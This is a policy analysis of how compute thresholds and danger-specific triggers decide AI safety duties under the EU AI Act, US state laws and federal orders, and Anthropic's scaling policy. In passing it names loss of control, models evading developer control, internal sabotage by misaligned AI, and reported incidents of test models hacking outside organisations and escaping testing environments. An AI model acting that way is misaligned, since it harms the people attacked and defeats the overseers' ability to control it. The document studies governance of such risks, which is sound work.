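All GPAI providers have to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. The European Commission exempts models with a free and open-source licence from some of the documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models:

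- evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing
- assessing and reducing systemic risks
- tracking and reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The duties don't vary with the danger, so the risk assessment has to establish which safeguards each model needs.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. A new provider of an ordinary GPAI model only has to document its own changes, but one of a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

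Few modifications are that large. Even the further training that produced DeepSeek's R1 used only about a quarter as much compute as the original training, so an outside company that did the same would stay below the one-third threshold. The rule exempts thousands of small companies that adapt models for their own customers. But like any percentage rule, it will miss a company that restores a dangerous skill with a little fine-tuning. The Code of Practice covers part of this gap by requiring the original developer's safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them through fine-tuning, though this may be difficult once people have downloaded the model.

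### Two definitions that fit together badly

The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, but defines systemic risk separately. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

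A model can therefore have the capabilities without posing the risk, like the well-guarded model in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Whether the Act covers such a model affects what a provider has to prove in a rebuttal. Good safeguards could be enough if coverage depends on risk, but only evidence of weaker performance would help if it depends on capability.

The capability reading works better in practice because safeguards can fail, and the duties exist partly to make providers test them. A provider that avoided the duties by describing its safeguards might never have to show that they work.

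The definitions also conflict as models age. The capabilities of "the most advanced" models rise every few months, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 may no longer match the leading models in 2027. If the definitions are read literally, the danger it poses would then no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though that danger would be no smaller.

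Reach causes a third difficulty. Recital 111 and Annex XIII allow the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk because it has many users, even if its capabilities are modest. But the main harms of such a model, such as bias that affects millions of people, are hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to those capabilities, so the Commission could designate the model and then find that its provider had no systemic risk to assess.

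### The four named dangers

The Safety and Security chapter of the code deals with the specific dangers. Its chairs and vice-chairs, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four risks that every signatory must assess for each systemic-risk model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
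- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The list is compulsory, so signatories can't avoid the definitional problem by arguing that one of these dangers is not specific to the newest models.

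For each danger, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with its risk tiers, which are the Code's safeguard triggers. The tiers may include risk estimates and other evidence as well as capabilities. The developer must allow a safety margin for poor elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. It must also forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

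The Code doesn't specify where companies should set the tiers. One company could require stronger cyber safeguards when a model completes a simulated network attack in 10% of attempts, and another could wait until it succeeds in 50%. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, receives each company's justification and can challenge it. Until it does, the companies decide how strict the Act's domain-specific triggers are.

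Signatories must also look for risks that are not on the list. They start from five broad types of harm (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and consider examples such as major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. These duties follow the argument from unlisted hazards quite closely, since crossing a general threshold obliges the developer to search for such hazards. However, a new risk counts only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. If tiers are unsuitable for such a risk, the developer may use other acceptance criteria, but it must use tiers for the four named dangers.

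Developers don't have to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute notes that those who don't must show another way that they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and should expect more questions.

### Quick tests and relief for similar models

A full assessment is expensive, so the Code requires one only before a model's release and when something important changes, such as further training, new tools or more computation at inference. Between full assessments, the developer runs quick tests at trigger points it chooses. These tests don't have to meet the Code's full scientific standards. If the tests, incidents or monitoring after release suggest a problem, the developer has to investigate further.

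A developer gets some relief if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of it, so in practice it will usually be one of the developer's own models. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

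1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the danger to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher on any relevant quick benchmark, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The comparison is made separately for each risk. In a made-up example, the reference model scored 45% on a virology test and 30% on a hacking test, while a new, smaller model scores 41% and 44%. The new model could qualify for biology but not for cyber offence. The developer would then not have to give outside evaluators free access to check the biological risk after release. But if the new model were among its most capable, the developer would still have to update its safety report every six months, because the exemption requires the model to qualify for every identified risk.

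This is more precise than an exemption based on a general score, but it has two weaknesses. First, older reference models qualify by date, so some may never have undergone a full assessment. The only check on them is that the developer must have no reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable. Second, the developer benefits when the new model scores low, so it has a reason not to try hard to bring out the model's abilities. The Code tries to limit this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin for measurement error.

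Another exemption is a general trigger with a relative threshold. Signatories do not have to apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. Since the best downloadable models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones, a signatory may not have to protect a closed model for long.

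However, "inferior" makes sense only if models can be ranked in a single order. A closed model might have a lower general score than the best downloadable model but be better at biology, and so be worth stealing. The exemption would be safer if it required the model to be inferior with respect to each of the four named dangers.

### Pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold

In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs behind the Code, also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted a more workable version.

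An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would pass 10^25 in the coming months, which is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a new threshold by early December.

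Recital 111 provides for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve, but does not specify whether it should rise or fall. Regulators would lower it to keep covering models at a fixed level of ability, or raise it to cover only the leading models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which favours raising it.

Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, would put Llama 3.1 405B below it and reduce false alarms. It would also make designation more important, because the Commission would have to identify any dangerous models between 10^25 and 10^26 itself. The same internal note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as low priority, though it was unclear whether that ruled out action in 2026. Without a practical way to designate smaller models, a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss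 more dangerous models. The Commission should therefore settle how it will apply Annex XIII before it raises the threshold, or at least at the same time.

The Commission can amend the number without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, kept this procedure. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

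The Omnibus left Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. In this area, it mainly changed supervision. When a company builds a product on its own GPAI model, the AI Office now supervises the product as well as the model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance. The Office can inspect business premises in the EU and question staff about these products.

### Enforcement so far

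The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before the duties began, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company solely for refusing a request for information.

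The Commission used its information powers within weeks. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* describes questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission didn't name the companies, and it left out some developers it was already in close contact with.

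Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the list, or to have announced any designation below the threshold or any decision on a rebuttal. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Commission has corrected any of the compute threshold's errors. In August the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), but that law regulates online services, not models, and designates them by their number of users.

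Staffing may be one constraint. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. If only half of the 77 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast were on sale in Europe, those 40 people would have about one model each. Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

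The first difficult case concerns models that were still being tested. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. By the end of July, the Commission was talking to both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By October it was investigating, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Commission was still questioning both companies in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

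It is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, because Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, an unreleased model is not a GPAI model, so its developer has no duties even if the model has already caused harm. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases publicly. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, since they apply the duties from the start of the main training run. The Code likewise covers a model's whole life, and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

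The broad reading also fits the purpose of the compute threshold better. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it. If the duties started only at release, much of that benefit would be lost, and the rules would not cover an accident during testing, even for a model far above the 10^25 threshold.

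## Compute and company size in United States law

Coverage under American rules also depends on training compute, but the usual threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. Three states have recently passed laws that combine compute with company size. They drew on President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked, and a California bill that never took effect.

### The 2023 executive order

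*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls Executive Order 14110 the first living example of a compute threshold. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until those conditions were defined, the order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

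Developers above the threshold had to report their training plans, who held the model's parameters and how they protected those parameters. They also had to report red-teaming results. Until the government issued guidance on testing, this meant the results of any tests they had already run to see whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or replicate itself. Most of what they had to report about testing under this general trigger therefore concerned specific dangers.

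The order also required owners to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s, the chip Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation, so the requirement gave the government a second way to learn of a large training run.

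Another clause used compute as a proxy for one particular danger. It told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with potential for malicious hacking. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, a model counted as having that potential, without any test of its hacking ability, if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster of the size described above.

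### SB 1047: compute combined with cost

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill would also have applied to a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

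The cost condition would have worked like a compute threshold that rises automatically. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations. At that rate, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. If chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the same money would buy about 4.7 × 10^26 operations three years later. This would have exempted more small companies each year, but, like a relative threshold, it would also have exempted models no safer than those it once covered.

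Covered developers would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol, all before training began. Before release they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill listed four such harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
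- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The fourth entry left room for hazards that nobody had listed.

### Newsom's veto and the reply

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law about large models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive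 data.

The first complaint, that compute thresholds miss some models with important abilities, is a good one. Small biological models and distilled models can both have such abilities while falling below a threshold. The complaint about false alarms is only partly fair. Size and cost alone triggered the requirements for a protocol, a shutdown capability and a yearly audit, but the ban on release depended on the assessed risk. The point about high-risk settings applies better to software that decides on loans or medical treatment than to weapons. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it for writing emails.

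Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied the following month that the alternative would hurt the companies that critics wanted to protect. If the law were based only on actual risk, regardless of size, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. To use invented figures, if developers released 1,000 models a year and a full set of tests cost $500,000, testing every model would cost $500 million, while testing the 20 largest would cost $10 million. Transformer therefore favours using compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide any restrictions.

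This is a good argument against a rule that tests every model, and Newsom's message does not explain how a regulator would assess actual risk without such a rule. But the argument assumes that dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, which is plausible for general-purpose models and much less so for specialised ones. It also barely addresses what happens later, when better algorithms bring the same abilities to smaller models, and Transformer expressly sets aside whether thresholds should then rise or fall. A second trigger for specialised models, based on their training data for example, would meet much of Newsom's objection without making every start-up pay for tests.

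### The three state laws

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law with the same compute figure, the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) added most of SB 53's text to New York's RAISE Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state to enact such a law, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind. Illinois did so with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

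| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
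| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws apply to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. A protein model would probably fall outside this definition however much compute it used. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 operations by dividing the work into stages. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below the American one. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states.

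The revenue figure divides the covered developers into two groups. Any "frontier developer", one that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a frontier safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The fines in the table apply only to large frontier developers, so the state can't impose them on a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

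Suppose two companies each use 2 × 10^26 operations to train equally capable models. One has revenue of $2 billion, and the other has $3 billion from investors but no product yet. The first must explain how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results, while the second need only publish items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Although revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, it poorly predicts whether the company can build a dangerous model.

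New York's original definition would have covered the second company. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version signed in December 2025 set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted California's definitions instead. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates that amendment to 27 March 2026. The amendment gave companies one definition to follow in both states, but it removed the distillation clause, which had addressed one of the best-known weaknesses of a compute threshold.

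### General entry, named harms

Once a company is inside the rules, general capability matters much less. The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

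- by giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by doing something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and the protections it applies as a result. The states require domain-specific safeguard triggers but let companies set them, much as the European code does. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so a voluntary promise gains legal force once it is in the framework. The company can change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois audit checks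 whether a company has complied with these duties, so an auditor could pass a company whose thresholds were too lenient.

The list is narrower than the one in SB 1047 and has no entry for other grave harms. Its cyber entry also requires the model to act without meaningful oversight, whereas SB 1047 included a model that gave precise instructions for an attack. If a criminal used a model to write exploits but directed every step, the damage would probably not count, however large. Claude Mythos Preview raised this kind of concern. The weapons entry, by contrast, requires only that the model give expert-level help.

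California's legislators conceded part of Newsom's earlier objection in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible criteria for an entry trigger, but the stated aim is to keep the definitions focused on frontier models and well-resourced developers, so updates seem more likely to raise the threshold than to cover dangerous small models. The department can only recommend, so any change needs another act of the legislature.

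### Regulating companies instead of models

The state laws sort companies by revenue, but no duty applies until a company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes replacing this model condition with a trigger based on the company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research and development or on compute. A company above the threshold would have duties covering its activities as a whole, though some duties could still concern particular models.

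Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often relies on proxies and object only to using training compute as one. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved by using more compute when it answered, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A company trigger would have covered both models because OpenAI trained them.

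A company trigger would also avoid some awkward questions about which models a compute threshold covers, because the answers would no longer decide who has duties. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count? If models one day keep learning while people use them, does all that use count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold, should the successor be covered too? Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and not in another.

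A further reason is that some risks, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee, concern the company rather than any one model. Another is that a trigger that required a clearly dangerous property would take effect too late, because a main purpose of the rules is to help the public and the government recognise such properties as they emerge. This second reason supports general triggers of any kind, including compute.

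The most serious objection is that small companies can have dangerous models. A spending threshold high enough to single out the five to ten American firms at the frontier would miss a biology start-up or a team that downloads a strong model and fine-tunes it for hacking. As algorithms improved, it would also miss more general-purpose developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the most advanced systems and leave room for other kinds of rule, so the objection doesn't refute it, but their trigger covers small models only when a large company makes them.

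Spending has measurement problems too. A carmaker might spend billions on self-driving software and never train a model that could help with a weapon. A search company uses the same chips and engineers for advertising and for AI research, and its accountants would have some freedom in dividing the costs. A foreign developer with cheaper staff could do the same work for less. Auditors are at least familiar with such disputes, which would arise once a year for each company instead of at every training run.

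A related proposal in Lawfare would bind all frontier developers to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to federal court. It too would need a definition of a frontier developer.

### Federal proposals in 2026

The federal government has moved towards a domain-specific trigger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires agencies to develop classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The benchmarks would measure hacking ability directly, whereas in 2023 the government used 10^26 operations as a proxy for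 it.

This should identify dangerous hacking ability more accurately, but a company can't predict the result of a secret test, and outsiders can't check it. Those defects matter less while participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to participate, and that narrow criteria could leave gaps. It also mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, some developers face the burdens of a domain-specific trigger without knowing its criteria.

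In Congress, the main bipartisan text is a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) attributes the draft to Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. According to EY, it runs to more than 250 pages and would require frontier developers to undergo outside audits, publish transparency reports and report incidents. Its requirements, like those of the state laws, would therefore depend on the class of developer and not on whether tests find a danger.

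Congress's choice of entry trigger could spread to the states, whether it builds on that draft or on the one Anthropic has circulated. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the recommendations from California's yearly review must align with any federal definition that is consistent with the state law's purposes.

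## How developers' safety frameworks combine the two

American state laws and the European code both leave developers to set their own thresholds for particular dangers. Several companies were already doing this in their frontier safety frameworks, which usually work in two steps. A general signal, such as a rise in effective compute, prompts the company to test a model thoroughly. Thresholds for specific dangers then determine which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months.

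### A fourfold rise in effective compute

Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, shows the two steps. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this description if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise it needed no further testing unless the staff member responsible for the policy ordered it.

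A fourfold rise in effective compute does not have to mean four times as many operations. It means the performance that the older model's method would have reached with four times the training compute. If the older model took 10^25 operations, a developer could reach the checkpoint in any of these ways:

- 4 × 10^25 operations with the same algorithms
- 2 × 10^25 operations with algorithms twice as efficient
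- 10^25 operations with algorithms four times as efficient

A plain compute threshold would rank these three models differently, whereas effective compute treats them as equals.

A developer reaches the checkpoint more often when progress is faster. A later version of the policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months (ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years), so the six-month limit would usually come first. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure improvements made after pre-training. It extended the limit from three months to six in October 2024 because its teams were prioritizing frequent tests over better ones.

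Each model was compared with the last fully tested one, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger testing. A sudden jump in one skill was harder to catch, because Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pre-training, on a weighted mix of relevant subjects such as coding and science. Such a measure might miss gains like those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking score more than doubled through post-training, only three months after its predecessor's release. A similar model at Anthropic might have reached neither checkpoint, leaving testing to someone's discretion.

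Once full testing began, the thresholds were domain-specific. "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" are Anthropic's names for successively stricter sets of protections.

| Danger | What the model can do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower threshold | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft |
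| Weapons, upper threshold | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop such weapons | ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had yet to specify |
| AI research, lower threshold | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals |
| AI research, upper threshold | Dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

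Anthropic's lower weapons threshold required limits on what customers could do, because the main worry was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. At the lower research threshold, Anthropic was more concerned that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which limits on customers would not prevent.

Anthropic would also use the general measure to decide when to pause training. If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, the company would pause the training of any new model that matched it in effective compute. It would thus apply a finding about one danger to a model that it had not yet tested for that danger. This was a reasonable precaution because Anthropic could end the pause as soon as its security improved.

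### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it found the domain-specific thresholds hard to apply and "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

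In these cases Anthropic applied the safeguards to its own models anyway. It had also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to convince governments and competitors to act, but its case was weak because it was uncertain whether its models had crossed one.

Higher thresholds also required safeguards that one company might be unable to provide. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards leniently, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Version 3 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations now call for a strong argument that the developer has contained the risk, instead of listing fixed controls for each level.

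This approach works better when evidence is inconclusive, but it makes a breach harder to identify, because outsiders can more easily check whether a company has installed a required control than whether its argument is strong enough. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate, although some cases also need approval from the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. In an outside review of an early argument, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

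### What now prompts a Risk Report

A Risk Report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic now publishes these reports mainly on a schedule, every three to six months under version 3.4, which has been in force since July 2026. Each report covers all public models and any internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It also covers other internal models if they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports.

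Two events call for an extra analysis between reports:

- **General:** Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed publicly.
- **Domain-specific:** Anthropic finds that an internal model's risks of misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than any it has analysed publicly. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". This lets Anthropic account for improvements that effective compute wouldn't measure, but outsiders can't easily tell when an analysis is overdue.

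Version 3.4 names four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** the model can replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage.
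- **Automated research:** AI can do the work of large teams of leading researchers, or dramatically accelerate it.

The list no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons, or hacking, which Anthropic had never given a threshold of its own.

Anthropic made the entry on new weapons more precise in May 2026. In the February version, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" an expert-backed team. The test is now whether it could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The new test identifies a bottleneck and compares the model with a fixed baseline instead of its predecessor.

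The misalignment threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. A company could cross it by giving an existing model access to more of the company's systems, even if the model's training compute, benchmark scores and skill at sabotage stayed the same. The company therefore has to reapply this kind of safeguard trigger whenever it expands the model's role.

### Automated research and the rate of progress

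The threshold for automated research names one danger but relies partly on a general measure. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires three things:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in aggregate capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
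2. Automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples its training compute each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years in succession would give

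9 × 9 = 81

The doubled rate is therefore an 81-fold rise in a year, not an 18-fold one. At that rate, a fourfold rise would take less than four months.

If training compute still only tripled, doubling overall progress would require better algorithms to provide the remaining factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation. Researchers also need computation for experiments, so the rate of discovery rises less than their working speed. In a simple model where labour and computation matter equally, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery and nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra suggests that today's figure may be about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up,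 but METR has found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

Anthropic has revised the threshold's definition repeatedly. The February version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. The July version does not count AI acceleration that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 16 points a year and would now rise by only eight without AI. AI that keeps the increase at 16 doubles the rate of progress but does not meet the threshold, because progress is no faster than before.

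The condition about causes had already mattered for Claude Mythos Preview. In the months before that model, progress on Anthropic's index was 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, but the company did not attribute this to AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes its explanation that human research accounted for the gains it could identify. Anthropic had interviewed the researchers, and conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. People without access to the company's records can compare scores on a published index but cannot judge why they rose.

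### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version of the report, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

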